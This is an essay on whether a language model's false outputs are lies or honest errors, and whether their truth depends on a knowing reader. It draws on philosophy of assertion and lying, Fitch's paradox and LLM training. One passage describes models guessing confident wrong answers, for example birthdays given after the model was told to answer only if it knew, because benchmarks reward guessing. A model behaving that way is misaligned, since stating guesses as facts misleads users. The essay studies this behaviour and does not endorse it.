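# Can a language model lie or be sincerely wrong, and does the truth of its output depend on a human who knows?

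## Truth, assertion, sincerity and lying: the distinctions the question needs

The sentence "Moundou is the capital of Chad" is false no matter who or what produces it, because the capital is N'Djamena. A pupil who confuses the two cities and says it in class has made a mistake. Someone who knows the right answer and says it to a rival before a quiz, hoping the rival will lose a point, has lied. A quizmaster who reads it aloud as one of several options has done neither. A chatbot, a program that answers typed questions with text from a large language model, may also produce the sentence when a user asks about Chad.

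Some people call a chatbot's false output a lie, and others call it an error. Some hold that the text is neither true nor false until a person who knows the facts reads it. "Output" here means the text a model produces, whether or not anyone has said anything by it. The disagreement confuses four questions: whether the output has a truth value, whether anyone asserted it, whether the speaker believed it, and who can tell whether it is true. These questions are also distinct for human speech, and philosophers developed most of the vocabulary for distinguishing them long before chatbots existed.

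### Propositions and assertions

A proposition is what a declarative sentence represents as being the case. A French speaker who says "Moundou est la capitale du Tchad" expresses the same proposition as the pupil. The proposition's truth value, true or false, depends on which city is Chad's capital.

A person asserts a proposition by putting it forward as true, so that others can hold her to it. The logicians Gottlob Frege and C. S. Peirce both insisted on distinguishing the assertion from the proposition, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* recounts. Peirce pointed out that a proposition stays the same whether one affirms it, doubts it, asks about it or merely voices it. Frege's test case is the conditional. A teacher who says "If Moundou is the capital of Chad, this atlas is wrong" has, like the quizmaster, uttered the false sentence about Moundou without asserting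 it.

Philosophers agree on examples of assertion much more than on what makes them assertions. One idea, at least as old as Kant, is that to assert something is to express a belief in it. But liars assert things they don't believe, so Max Black and Donald Davidson proposed the weaker condition that the speaker represents herself as believing what she says. An actor who says "I'm in the biology department" on stage also represents himself, in a way, as believing it, yet he asserts nothing. Philosophers have found it hard to specify a sense of "represent" that excludes him.

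Paul Grice's work on meaning yields a definition of assertion based on the speaker's intentions. The speaker intends the hearer to believe the proposition, to recognise that intention, and to believe the proposition partly because of that recognition. This definition fits someone misleading a quiz rival very well, but it is a poor fit for a suspect who repeats a denial for hours with no hope of convincing anyone.

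Other accounts look at the conversation or its consequences. In Robert Stalnaker's model, an assertion that the hearers accept adds its content to the common ground, the stock of propositions the parties take for granted while they talk. Assumptions and conjectures do that too, so the model does not single assertion out. Peirce thought that an asserter takes on a liability: if the proposition turns out false, and she has no good excuse, others may penalise her. Robert Brandom put the weight on what comes next, since the asserter must defend the claim when someone challenges it, and hearers may draw conclusions from it on her authority. These last accounts ask much less about the speaker's inner life than Grice's does, which matters for any speaker whose inner life is in doubt. (Whether a chatbot meets the conditions of any of them is a separate argument.)

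An assertion is sincere when the speaker believes what she asserts. Sincerity does not require truth: the muddled pupil is perfectly sincere.

### What a speaker ought to assert

Much of the recent philosophy of assertion concerns a rule. Timothy Williamson proposed in 1996 that a single norm governs assertion and makes it the kind of act it is, rather as the rules of chess make a move a move. A speaker who breaks the norm has still asserted; what counts is that the norm applies to her. The main candidates are these:

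- The knowledge norm: assert only what you know.
- The truth norm: assert only what is true.
- The justification norm: assert only what you have good grounds to believe.
- The belief norm: assert only what you believe.

The norms differ on honest mistakes. Suppose the pupil got Moundou from a misprint in a good atlas. She believes what she says and has decent grounds for it, so she satisfies the belief and justification norms but breaks the other two. A liar whose statement happens to be true satisfies only the truth norm.

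Experiments on ordinary speakers have supported different candidate norms. John Turri told participants about Maria, whose inventory wrongly lists a 1990 Rolex, and asked whether she should tell a guest that she has one. Most said no, which seemed to favour a norm that requires truth. Reuter and Brössel then noticed that Maria knew her inventory was sometimes mistaken, and that "should she say it?" differs from "may she say it?". When they changed both, most participants said she may. Marsili and Wiegmann traced much of the conflict to the word "should", which participants had taken to mean "what would serve her aims". The later studies favour the justification norm, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the matter as open. If the justification norm is right, a speaker can assert a falsehood without breaking any rule of assertion.

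### Lying and deceiving

No definition of lying is accepted by everyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) sets out the traditional one, which has four conditions: a person makes a statement, believes it is false, addresses it to someone else, and intends that person to believe it. The saboteur before the quiz meets all four. The pupil fails the second, and the quizmaster fails the fourth, since he doesn't want anyone to believe the wrong option because he said it.

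The definition assumes more about the speaker's mind than it first appears to, even in the word "statement." On a common analysis by Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan, a speaker states something only if he believes his words have a standard use for expressing it, and utters them intending the hearer to recognize that he is using them that way. A person can also lie through a machine, for instance by typing false answers into a cash dispenser, but the liar is still the person typing.

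On the traditional account, to deceive someone is to intentionally cause them to have a false belief that you know or believe to be false. Deception therefore has to succeed, while a lie that nobody believes is still a lie. A person can also deceive without lying. In a well-known example, John asks Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week, and she answers that Valentino has been sick with mononucleosis for two weeks. Her answer is true, but it misleads John, because she went out with Valentino last night.

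The liveliest dispute is over whether lying requires an intention to deceive. Thomas Carson describes a student who cheated and tells the dean that he didn't. The student knows that the dean knows he cheated, and denies it only because the dean never punishes anyone without a confession. He has no hope of being believed, but many people would still say he lied. Philosophers who count such bald-faced denials as lies define a lie as an insincere assertion, or as an insincere statement whose truth the speaker vouches for. Their opponents, the deceptionists, reply that the student does intend to deceive, or that he isn't asserting anything because both parties know the denial is for show. The second reply has some force against Carson, who thinks two cynical negotiators don't lie when they misstate their final price, because neither vouches for it to the other, and it is hard to see why the student's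 case differs.

Surveys have not settled whether lying requires an intention to deceive. Arico and Fallis asked ordinary speakers about bald-faced lies, and their study is among those suggesting that people accept some lies without deception, but results across such studies are mixed. In *Lying by explaining*, Gaszczyk and Krogulska (2024) tested false explanations. In their example, John, a physics teacher at a summer camp, tells primary-school pupils that electrons circle the nucleus like planets, which he knows to be false. In one version he does it because the accurate model would only confuse them, and in the other because he wants to deceive them. If lying is insincere assertion, John lies both times. Across three experiments, participants were more likely to call a false explanation a lie when the speaker meant to deceive. This is decent evidence that intention affects how people use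 the word. It doesn't show that every lie needs an intention to deceive, and Gaszczyk and Krogulska claim only that some cases require an extra condition.

Definitions of lying differ on whether a lie must be false. In Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, the prisoner Pablo Ibbieta tries to mislead his captors by telling them that his comrade Gris is hiding in the cemetery. He believes Gris is with his cousins, but Gris has gone to the cemetery, and the guards find him there. The traditional definition makes Ibbieta a liar because he believed his statement was false. Carson's definitions also require the statement to be false, though he is prepared to drop that requirement. Turri and Turri found that people who hear that someone was "lying" strongly infer that the statement was false, and that people more readily call a statement a lie, unprompted, when it is false. They suggest that falsity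 may be a central feature of the typical lie, which still allows for atypical lies that are true. When researchers simply ask adults whether the speaker in a story like Ibbieta's lied, most say yes. The rest of the discussion follows the majority and counts a true statement as a lie if the speaker asserted it believing it false. Checking a statement against the facts therefore cannot, on its own, show whether it was a lie.

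### Six cases

The speaker's view of the sentence and the sentence's actual truth can combine in six ways. The table covers only speakers who are asserting the sentence, so it excludes the quizmaster.

| Speaker's view of the sentence | Sentence | Name | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believes it | True | Sincere truth | A pupil who knows the map says that N'Djamena is the capital |
| Believes it | False | Honest error | A pupil who has muddled the cities says that Moundou is |
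| Disbelieves it | False | Lie | A saboteur who knows the answer tells a rival that it is Moundou |
| Disbelieves it | True | Lie that happens to be true | A saboteur who thinks the answer is Moundou tells a rival that it is N'Djamena |
| Has no view | True | Indifferent truth | A guest with no idea announces that it is N'Djamena |
| Has no view | False | Indifferent falsehood | The same guest announces that it is Moundou |

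Some of these names are disputed. The fourth row can give odd results, as in Jennifer Lackey's example of Stella, a teacher who is a convinced creationist. Stella tells her class that *Homo sapiens* evolved from *Homo erectus* because she recognises that the evidence supports it. If she thinks the claim is false and wants her pupils to learn it, the traditional definition makes her a liar, though few people would want to call her one.

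Philosophers also disagree about the guest in the last two rows. He doesn't believe his sentence is false, so he isn't lying on the traditional definition. Carson is willing to count it as lying if a speaker merely doesn't believe what he vouches for, and Seana Shiffrin says the same of people who flatly assert things on which they have no opinion. Harry Frankfurt's term "bullshit", which some philosophers apply to chatbots, covers speech produced without concern for whether it is true. That overlaps with having no view, but a careful guesser has no settled view and does care about the truth, while an advertiser may know the truth and not care whether his copy matches it.

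To "sincerely assert a falsehood" is honest error, the second row of the table, though discussions of chatbots often treat it as a sort of lying. A speaker who is sincerely wrong believes the sentence, while a liar, on most definitions, believes it is false. Both therefore require a speaker with beliefs, and a model that has none can do neither. The exception is Carson's widest wording of the definition of lying, on which not believing the sentence is enough. Read literally, that might include a speaker with no beliefs, although he wrote it about persons. If a model does have beliefs, someone would still have to find out which one, if any, went with a particular output.

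### How a language model produces text

A language model is a large neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, or parameters. It takes in a stretch of text and computes a probability for every token that might come next. A token is a word or a piece of one. The software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the network again on the longer text, until the answer is complete. For a question $x$ and an output $o$ made of tokens $t_1$ to $t_N$, the log-probability of the whole output is the sum over its steps, as *Native Reasoning Models* (2026) sets out:

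$$\log \pi_\theta(o \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \pi_\theta(t_i \mid x, t_{<i})$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model with parameters $\theta$, and $t_{<i}$ is the tokens already written. Suppose that after "The capital of Chad is" the network gives N'Djamena a probability of 0.9 and Moundou 0.02, treating each name as one token. Software that samples from these probabilities will print Moundou about twice in a hundred runs, but if it always takes the most likely token, it will never print Moundou.

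The parameters start out random. In pretraining, developers feed the network a vast body of text and adjust the parameters so that it gives more probability to the token that came next. *RLP* (2025) describes this next-token prediction as the standard objective for pretraining. The adjustment works the same way on an accurate page about Chad and on a mistaken one. Facts affect the result through the text, for instance because far more pages name N'Djamena as its capital than Moundou. Pretraining produces a base model, which, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes, is generally not yet suited to practical use.

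Developers then train the model further to behave like an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, they continue the same kind of training on example questions with good answers. A common next step uses human ratings, as *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) outlines. People rank several outputs from best to worst. A second network, the reward model, is trained on these rankings to give any new output a single score that predicts how much people will like it. The language model then writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the language model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Because the score is based on raters' preferences, it favours truth to the extent that the raters could recognise truth and cared about it.

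Many recent models also write a reasoning trace, or chain of thought, before the answer. *Native Reasoning Models* treats the output as a pair, the trace $z$ and the final answer $y$. The model first learns to produce text in this form by fine-tuning on worked examples. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, it then attempts problems whose answers a program can check, such as sums or pieces of code, and training strengthens whatever led to a correct answer. The training signal on these problems therefore depends directly on whether the answer is correct.

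Developers combine these steps in different orders. Olmo 3, a family of openly documented models, has one version that follows instructions and another that reasons at length. According to *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), both start from a base already fine-tuned on reasoning traces. The instruction version then gets an extra round of fine-tuning, after which both versions are trained on preferences between answers and then with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *Olmo 3* (2025) also lists prompts for reinforcement learning in areas where no program can verify the answer. The finished reasoning model generates its trace token by token, in the same way as its answer.

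## The argument that only a human who knows makes an output true or false

A large language model (LLM) picks its tokens in the same way whether the sentence they form is true or false. Some writers infer that the difference between a right answer and a wrong one lies with the reader rather than in the model. The best-known version of this idea is a remark by Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, quoted by Willison (2023), that "hallucination is all LLMs do." Hallucination usually means a plausible falsehood in a model's output. Karpathy's point was that people use the word only when they judge the output factually wrong, although the model is doing what it always does.

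Pushed to its end, this thought becomes the evaluator-relative view: a model's output is true or false only relative to a person who knows which it is. Hardly anyone states it so baldly. Many people come close, and their words support four claims that stand or fall separately:

- The checking claim: only someone who knows the facts can tell which outputs are true.
- The meaning claim: the reader supplies the meaning, and without a meaning there is nothing to be true or false.
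- The no-distinction claim: the model itself draws no distinction between true and false sentences.
- The truth-value claim: whether an output is true or false depends on somebody's knowing it.

Only the truth-value claim is the evaluator-relative view proper. The others are often mistaken for it.

### Who claims what

The most common claim is that people must check a model's output, which concerns how they find out what is true. *In Large Language Models We Trust?*, an opinion piece in Communications of the ACM, points out that models cannot verify their own statements, so users must use other information to judge whether an output is truthful. *ChatGPT and the concept of 'truth'*, by the computer scientist Peter Van Roy (2023), tells university teachers to verify every statement. Hargadon (2026), in *Truth and AI*, recommends comparing several models with primary sources. *Human-AI Co-Interpretation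 for Responsible AI* (2026) recommends that readers treat outputs as proposals in a conversation, because people establish the warrant for a claim through dialogue, evidence and institutions.

Having a person who already knows the answer check a model's output is sound advice, but the checker doesn't have to be such a person. In Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Will Never Stop Hallucinating*, the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati proposes pairing models with verifiers, which may be people or automated programs. Logic is sometimes enough to find an error. Reiter's *Defining hallucination is not straightforward* describes a summary of a medical consultation that reports both no family history of bowel issues and a father with colon cancer. A reader can tell that at least one of these statements is false without knowing which.

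Van Roy also warns that readers project meaning onto text that may have none. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues that model outputs have none, because what words mean on a given occasion depends on the speaker's intentions, which models lack. Even if that is right and the reader has to interpret the output, the reader doesn't decide whether it is true. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) separates the two steps: someone has to map the string "Paris" to the proposition that Paris is the capital of France, and then the world determines whether that proposition is true. Reiter describes readers who disagreed about whether a sentence in a basketball report was accurate because some took "frontcourt" to mean three players and others took it to mean two. On either interpretation, what happened in the match determines whether the sentence is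 accurate.

Andrew Glassner argues in *Chatbots Hallucinate Everything, Always* that a chatbot does not distinguish between true and false outputs. He says that no mechanism in it determines whether a word refers to anything in the world. Furze (2026) reports in *What are AI hallucinations?* that Emily Bender, the linguist who co-wrote the paper that called language models "stochastic parrots", and her collaborators also see no real difference on the system's side. Hargadon agrees that truth is not an objective of next-token training, though he grants that models build internal representations that generalise beyond their training text.

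In the scholarly literature, the passage closest to the whole view is in the computer scientist Murray Shanahan's *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022). He wrote that the special relationship to truth of sentences that state propositions is "apparent only to the humans" who ask the questions or supplied the data, and that the model itself "has no notion of truth or falsehood". Shanahan is combining the checking claim with the no-distinction claim, though the passage is easy to misread as the truth-value claim. He takes for granted that the sentences are already true or false, since a relationship has to exist before it can be apparent to anyone. His example supports this reading. A system might register that "Burundi" is the likely continuation of "The country to the south of Rwanda is" without knowing any geography, and Burundi would still be south of Rwanda.

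The truth-value claim therefore has little support, and what support it has comes from work that ties truth to something other than an individual knower. The *Communications of the ACM* piece draws on the philosopher Bruno Latour to say that scientific truths are socially constructed, as communities test claims and come to agree on them. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) treats truth in language models as internal to a practice of discourse, so that a model's output of "P is true" indicates that the model is committed to P, not that P corresponds to the world. On either account, the truth of an output about the capital of Chad would depend on a community or a conversation, not on whether a particular user knows the answer.

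### A stopped clock and a guessing pupil

The same-process argument starts from the fair observation that the same process produces a model's true and false sentences. According to the argument, this means that nothing in the model makes some sentences true and others false, so the reader must do so.

A clock that stopped at ten past three shows the right time at ten past three in the afternoon, although nothing in its mechanism has changed. It is right then because the time is ten past three, and it would be right even if nobody were there to see it. Likewise, whether a model's output is true depends on the thing it is about, which the argument overlooks.

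A woman who glances at the stopped clock at the right moment forms a true belief about the time, but most philosophers would deny that she knows the time, since the clock would have shown the same thing at any hour. A uniform process can therefore be a reason not to rely on an output, even when the output is true.

This worry applies less to language models because they don't much resemble the clock. Their outputs vary with the question, and facts influence them through the text that people wrote. KMWorld's *On Chat AI and BS* holds that a model fabricates its true answers "in precisely the same way" as its false ones, and compares it to a person who constantly hallucinates oases in a desert that has some real ones. But the column also says that it is no accident when most of the output is true, because most of what people write contains truth about the world. *ChatGPT is bullshit* makes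 the same concession in a passage that Willison (2024) quotes: if people are more accurate than chance, true sentences will be more likely continuations than false ones. The paper adds that this doesn't give the chatbot any intention to convey truths. A clock that runs a little slow is a better comparison. The same mechanism produces its accurate and inaccurate readings, and people can still sensibly use it to decide when to have lunch.

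A guessing pupil is a harder case because she has a mind, but her guess can be true without her knowing the answer. Astral Codex Ten's *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations* compares a model's false answers to the author's habit of filling in "C" on multiple-choice tests when he didn't know the answer. Some of those guesses were right and others were wrong. If the examiner's answer key misprints Chad's capital as Moundou, he will mark a lucky guess of N'Djamena wrong, but the guess will still be true. So even a confident evaluator with an answer key can be wrong about whether an answer is true.

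KMWorld uses a similar case to argue that a model doesn't even make mistakes. If someone answers a true-false test by tossing a coin, it would be misleading to say that she made a mistake on question 7. That may be right, because she never had a view about question 7, but her answer is still wrong. The example therefore supports a conclusion only about the person answering, not about whether her answer is true.

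Producing truths and falsehoods by the same process isn't even enough to show that the answerer has no beliefs. The pupil with the misprinted atlas looks up every capital in the same way, gets Niger's right and Chad's wrong, and believes both answers.

### Why models guess

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues developed the comparison with exam-takers into a mathematical account. They asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly released model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. All three were wrong, since Kalai was born in the autumn. But even a reader who had never heard of him could tell that at least two of the dates were wrong, because a person has only one birthday.

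To explain such errors, Kalai and colleagues divide all plausible strings into a set $V$ of valid ones and a set $E$ of errors, and assume for the sake of argument that the training text contains no errors. Pretraining produces a base model, which gives each string $x$ a probability $\hat p(x)$. The model's error rate, $\text{err}$, is the total probability it gives to strings in $E$.

They then set up a yes-or-no task. Half of the examples come from the training text and the other half are errors picked at random, and a classifier has to say which strings are valid. Any base model can serve as the classifier: it counts a string as valid if it gives that string a probability above $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of possible errors. If $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the share of examples it gets wrong ("iiv" is for "Is it valid?"), then

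$$\text{err} \;\geq\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here $\delta$ measures how badly calibrated the model is. It is the difference between the total probability of the strings above the threshold under the model and their total probability in the training text.

The proof bounds the classifier's two kinds of mistake, rejecting a valid string and accepting an error. Each kind of example makes up half the task, so $2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the share of training text the classifier rejects plus the share of possible errors it accepts. Every error it accepts has a model probability above $1/|E|$, so the share of errors accepted is at most the total probability the model gives to them. The share of training text rejected is within $\delta$ of the probability the model gives to everything at or below the threshold. That probability is divided between errors and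 valid strings, and the valid strings have at most $1/|E|$ each, or $|V|/|E|$ together. The probabilities of the accepted and rejected errors add up to $\text{err}$, so $2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is at most $\text{err} + |V|/|E| + \delta$, which rearranges to the inequality.

A model with no information about one person's birthday might spread its probability evenly over 365 dates. There are 364 wrong dates, so the threshold is 1/364, and every date falls just below it at 1/365. The model therefore rejects every date, including the right one, and gets half the task wrong. The inequality then gives an error rate of at least $1 - 1/364$, about 99.7%. The actual rate, 364/365, is also about 99.7%.

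The bound is high for birthdays because no pattern connects people with dates. Spelling has patterns, so models can tell correct spellings from incorrect ones and rarely misspell words. For facts without a pattern, Kalai and colleagues relate the error rate to how often each fact appears in training. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, one should expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

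This complicates the no-distinction claim. A base model's probabilities do separate valid strings from errors, quite well where there are patterns and hardly at all for obscure birthdays. This separation falls far short of a notion of truth in Shanahan's sense, and on real training text a widespread misconception may also get a high probability. The theorem doesn't refute the truth-value claim, because it takes the division between $V$ and $E$ as given. But a string in $E$ counts as an error in the proof whether or not anyone notices it.

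Kalai and colleagues also give an example that casts doubt on how informative "the same process" is. Asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, which writes a reasoning trace, spelled the word out letter by letter and found one. Both models were predicting tokens, but describing them only that way leaves out why R1 succeeded, which is that it went through steps that lead to the right count.

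On this account, errors are inevitable only for calibrated base models. A system could avoid them by looking up a fixed set of questions in a database and otherwise saying "I don't know". Later training could move a model in that direction, but most of the tests that developers compete on reward guessing. They award one point for a correct answer and none for anything else, so a guess with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.3 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Kalai and colleagues examined ten prominent tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". They suggest stating a penalty for wrong answers in the question. If a wrong answer loses nine points, answering raises the expected score only when the model is more than 90% likely to be right.

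Abbott, in *"Why language models hallucinate"— according to OpenAI*, rejects the account, arguing that producing statements and assessing them are distinct abilities. Nobody expects a 3D printer to judge whether the objects it makes suit their purpose. The analogy fits pretraining, which doesn't label statements as true or false, but it fits less well after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which rewards correct statements, at least about sums and code.

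### Truths that nobody knows

The truth-value claim is about truth itself, so none of this evidence about models could establish it. On the morning of 1 January 2000, a shop till in N'Djamena contained some number of coins, but nobody counted them and no record survives. If a model outputs "The number of coins was even", no evaluator will ever be able to find out whether that sentence is true.

Most accounts of truth accept the following schema, which the logician Alfred Tarski made famous:

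$$\text{“}p\text{” is true if and only if } p$$

The truth-value claim, in its strict form, adds that "p" is true if and only if someone knows that p. Together with the schema, this implies that p holds exactly when someone knows it. Suppose nobody counted the coins in the till, so nobody knows whether their number was even. Then the number wasn't even, because nobody knows that it was, and it also isn't the case that it wasn't even, because nobody knows that it wasn't. This contradiction follows from just the schema, the strict claim and the assumption that the coins weren't counted.

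A defender might say that the output is neither true nor false until somebody finds out. This avoids the contradiction by giving up the schema, so the number of coins could be even while "The number of coins was even" was not true. "True" would then mean something like "known to be true", which we can already say without redefining "true". The definition is also circular, because knowing that N'Djamena is the capital requires that N'Djamena is the capital.

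The claim is also odd because it is supposed to apply to models' outputs but not to human speech. If a model's sentence and a pupil's sentence express the same proposition, they have the same truth value. Anyone who treats them differently must deny that the model's sentence expresses that proposition, which brings back the claim about meaning.

Researchers who measure hallucination do judge truth relative to a reference. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) checks each claim in an output against a reference world model, with a policy for resolving conflicts between sources, and labels it true, false or unknown. An output counts as a hallucination if at least one of its claims is labelled false. The reference need not be someone who knows the answer, and it can be wrong. Furze notes that a model can be faithful to a document while repeating something false. For example, if someone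 asks a model to summarise an atlas page with the Moundou misprint, a summary that repeats the misprint agrees with the page but is false about Chad.

### Truths that somebody could know

The obvious way to repair the argument is to replace "known" with "knowable", so that a sentence is true only if someone could come to know it, even if nobody ever does. Philosophers who tie truth to the possibility of verification have defended versions of this view for a century. It allows a sentence about the coins in the till to be true even if nobody counted them, since someone could have.

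In 1963 the logician Frederic Fitch published a proof that the repair is unstable. He credited it to an anonymous referee, whom historians later identified as Alonzo Church. Here $Kp$ means "someone at some time knows that p" and $\Diamond$ means "it is possible that", so the knowability principle is $p \rightarrow \Diamond Kp$, for every p. The proof also assumes that people know only truths and that anyone who knows a conjunction knows both parts.

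1. $p \land \neg Kp$. Suppose that p is a truth nobody ever knows.
2. $\Diamond K(p \land \neg Kp)$. By the knowability principle, someone could know the whole of line 1.
3. $K(p \land \neg Kp)$. Suppose that someone does.
4. $Kp \land K\neg Kp$. She then knows each part.
5. $Kp \land \neg Kp$. People know only truths, so the second part of line 4 gives $\neg Kp$, which contradicts the first.
6. $\neg\Diamond K(p \land \neg Kp)$. Line 3 led to a contradiction by logic alone, so it is impossible.
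7. $\neg(p \land \neg Kp)$. Lines 2 and 6 conflict, so the supposition in line 1 was false.
8. $p \rightarrow Kp$. In classical logic this follows from line 7.

Since p could be anything, the modest claim that truths are knowable implies the strict claim that every truth is known by someone at some time. The till that nobody counted is therefore a problem again.

Michael Dummett, the leading modern defender of the link between truth and verification, answered in 2001 by limiting the principle to basic statements. On his account, a basic statement is true if someone could know it, and the truth of a compound statement depends on its parts. The conjunction in line 1 is compound, so line 2 doesn't follow. But Dummett did not say which statements are basic, and it is fair to ask why truth should consist in knowability for basic statements but not for compound ones.

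Neil Tennant's narrower restriction, in *The Taming of the True* (1997), applies the principle only to propositions that someone could know without contradiction. Lines 3 to 5 show that the conjunction in line 1 isn't one of them. Critics objected that this just exempts the counterexample. Tennant replies that the dispute was never really about such trick sentences, and that the two sides still have plenty to disagree about.

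Intuitionists, who hold that a mathematical statement is true only if there is a proof of it, accept everything down to line 7 but reject line 8 because of how they understand "not". Jülich (2026), in *Upholding Epistemic Agency*, explains that on the reading they inherited from L. E. J. Brouwer and Arend Heyting, proving "not p" means having a method for turning any supposed proof of p into a contradiction. Without the classical rule for removing double negations, line 7 yields only $p \rightarrow \neg\neg Kp$. Timothy Williamson pointed out in 1982 that an intuitionist can accept this formula without holding that every truth is known.

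The reply works as logic, but it has a price outside mathematics. Line 7 still implies, intuitionistically, that if nobody ever knows p, then not p. Philip Percival objected that this is absurd for ordinary facts. An intuitionist can answer that "nobody ever knows p" must mean that someone could derive a contradiction from the supposition that p becomes known, and nobody could do that for the coins. But then she has no way to say the plain thing about the till, that as it happens nobody will ever know. Brouwer himself was stricter still, and held that there are no "non-experienced truths". (A machine-written proof that a program has checked and no person has read would have been an awkward case for him.)

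Even if one of these replies succeeds, it does little to support the evaluator-relative view. "N'Djamena is the capital of Chad" counts as basic for Dummett on any natural way of drawing the line, and it passes Tennant's test too. On their principles, its truth requires that somebody could know it, not that any particular reader does. Somebody can know it, whether or not the chatbot's user does.

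### Truth relative to an assessor

A serious theory holds that the truth of a sentence depends on who is assessing it. John MacFarlane developed it in *Assessment Sensitivity* (2014), chiefly for words whose application seems to vary with a point of view. Suppose a child says "Liquorice is tasty" but grows up to hate it and takes the statement back. MacFarlane argues that a taste claim is true or false relative to the assessor's standard of taste, so the same statement is true by the child's standard and false by the adult's.

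This treatment plausibly fits some model outputs. Reiter asks whether it is a hallucination to describe a tourist attraction as "close" when it is ten kilometres away. A cyclist and a family with a pushchair may disagree about whether it is close, and it isn't obvious that either is wrong.

"Moundou is the capital of Chad" has no such standard that could vary. Someone who says it and then learns that the capital is N'Djamena takes back her statement because it was wrong when she made it, whereas the adult who no longer likes liquorice needn't think she was wrong as a child. Capitals do depend on people, since a city is a capital because a state treats it as one, and Chad could move its government to Moundou. But the people who decide this are in Chad's institutions, and reading a chatbot's answer doesn't affect which city is the capital.

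MacFarlane's theory comes closest to the evaluator-relative view in its treatment of "might". On his account, "Moundou might be the capital" is true relative to someone whose information leaves it open, and false relative to someone who knows it isn't. The assessor's knowledge affects the truth value here because of what "might" means. Without that word, the sentence is about Chad, and its truth doesn't depend on what anyone knows.

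### A rule for when a machine may assert

People drawn to the evaluator-relative view often worry that chatbots flatly state things nobody has checked. Jülich's Brouwerian assertibility constraint is a proposed rule aimed at this practical worry. Where the stakes are high, as in law, health or politics, a system may assert or deny a claim only if it can show a certificate, meaning evidence that others can inspect and challenge. Otherwise it must return "Undetermined", with a reason.

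The simplest illustration is a system that makes a decision when a score reaches a threshold $\tau$. Suppose it can't compute the score exactly but can prove that it lies between $\ell$ and $u$. The rule is then:

- Asserted, if $\ell \geq \tau$.
- Denied, if $u < \tau$.
- Undetermined, in every other case.

With a threshold of 0.8, an interval from 0.74 to 0.86 does not settle whether the score meets it. If more computation narrows the interval to between 0.82 and 0.85, the system may assert that the score meets the threshold. These bounds become too wide to be useful for very large networks, so Jülich allows weaker statistical guarantees instead. He also shows that a system that never left a question undetermined and always had a sound certificate for its answer would have to contain a method for settling every question in its scope, which few systems do.

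Despite its name, the rule doesn't depend on Brouwer's theory of truth, which Jülich says he does not adopt. He applies the three statuses to the system's entitlement to speak. "Undetermined" means that no adequate certificate was available within the agreed time and evidence, and it leaves open whether the claim is true. Someone who thinks the till held either an even or an odd number of coins, regardless of what anyone knows, can accept the rule in full. The rule is a norm of assertion, close to the justification norm.

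If anything, the rule relies on the ordinary idea of truth, because a certificate is sound only if what it certifies is true. A proof that a score exceeds 0.8 is only about the score, so to show something about Chad the system also needs public records, which sometimes contain misprints. A chatbot that followed the rule could therefore assert a well-certified falsehood, and it would often have to withhold a truth. Jülich also acknowledges that a company could abuse the rule by setting the requirements so that its system outputs "Undetermined" whenever an answer would be inconvenient, and he wants outside auditors to check the requirements.

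### What follows for lying

Whether a speaker lies depends on what she believes, and none of the four claims mentions what the model believes. Even if the truth-value claim were correct, it wouldn't show that models can't lie, since a lie can happen to be true. Reaching that conclusion from any of the four claims requires the further premise that models have no beliefs. The KMWorld column adds this premise, arguing that a model isn't lying because it has no view of the world that it knows is true, and no intentions.

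The no-distinction claim offers the most natural support for that premise. *Are language models rational?* (2024) explains that truth is the standard of correctness for belief but not for imagining. If truth were not the standard for anything in a model, nothing in it would be a belief. But the same paper also gives the simplest argument that models have beliefs, which is that models that can name the capital of France seem to know it, and whatever knows something believes it. The weak point in that argument is that people can learn facts from something that merely carries information.

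Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, complains that readers took his earlier paper to be reductionist. He distinguishes the bare function that turns tokens into probabilities from the chatbot built around it, and treats the question of whether these larger systems have beliefs as a question about how we should use the word "belief".

Views about truth don't settle whether a model can lie. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* rejects truth as correspondence with the world but describes models as having beliefs, which leaves room for them to lie. An early article on ChatGPT in The Conversation doesn't deny that the model has beliefs, but concludes that it can give false statements and not lie, because it offers no assurance that what it says is true. That argument is about assertion, and it would also rule out honest error.

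Guessing is the hardest case for anyone who credits models with beliefs. The Astral Codex Ten essay was going to be titled "Lies, Not Hallucinations" until friends persuaded its author that a model with no better answer is giving its best guess. But a best guess at an unknown birthday has about a 1 in 365 chance of being right. A person who stated such a date flatly, after being told to answer only if she knew, would be asserting something she thought almost certainly false. Philosophers haven't settled whether thinking a claim almost certainly false amounts to believing it false, even for people.

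## Whether a model's words mean anything without a reader

If readers supply all the meaning of a model's outputs, then "Moundou is the capital of Chad" displayed on a screen nobody reads expresses no proposition, so it isn't false.

### Ants in the sand

Hilary Putnam's chapter *Brains in a vat* (1981) opens with an ant that crawls across a patch of sand and happens to leave a track that looks like a caricature of Winston Churchill. Putnam asks whether the ant has drawn Churchill, and he expects most people to say that it hasn't. The ant has never seen Churchill or a picture of him, and it didn't intend to depict him.

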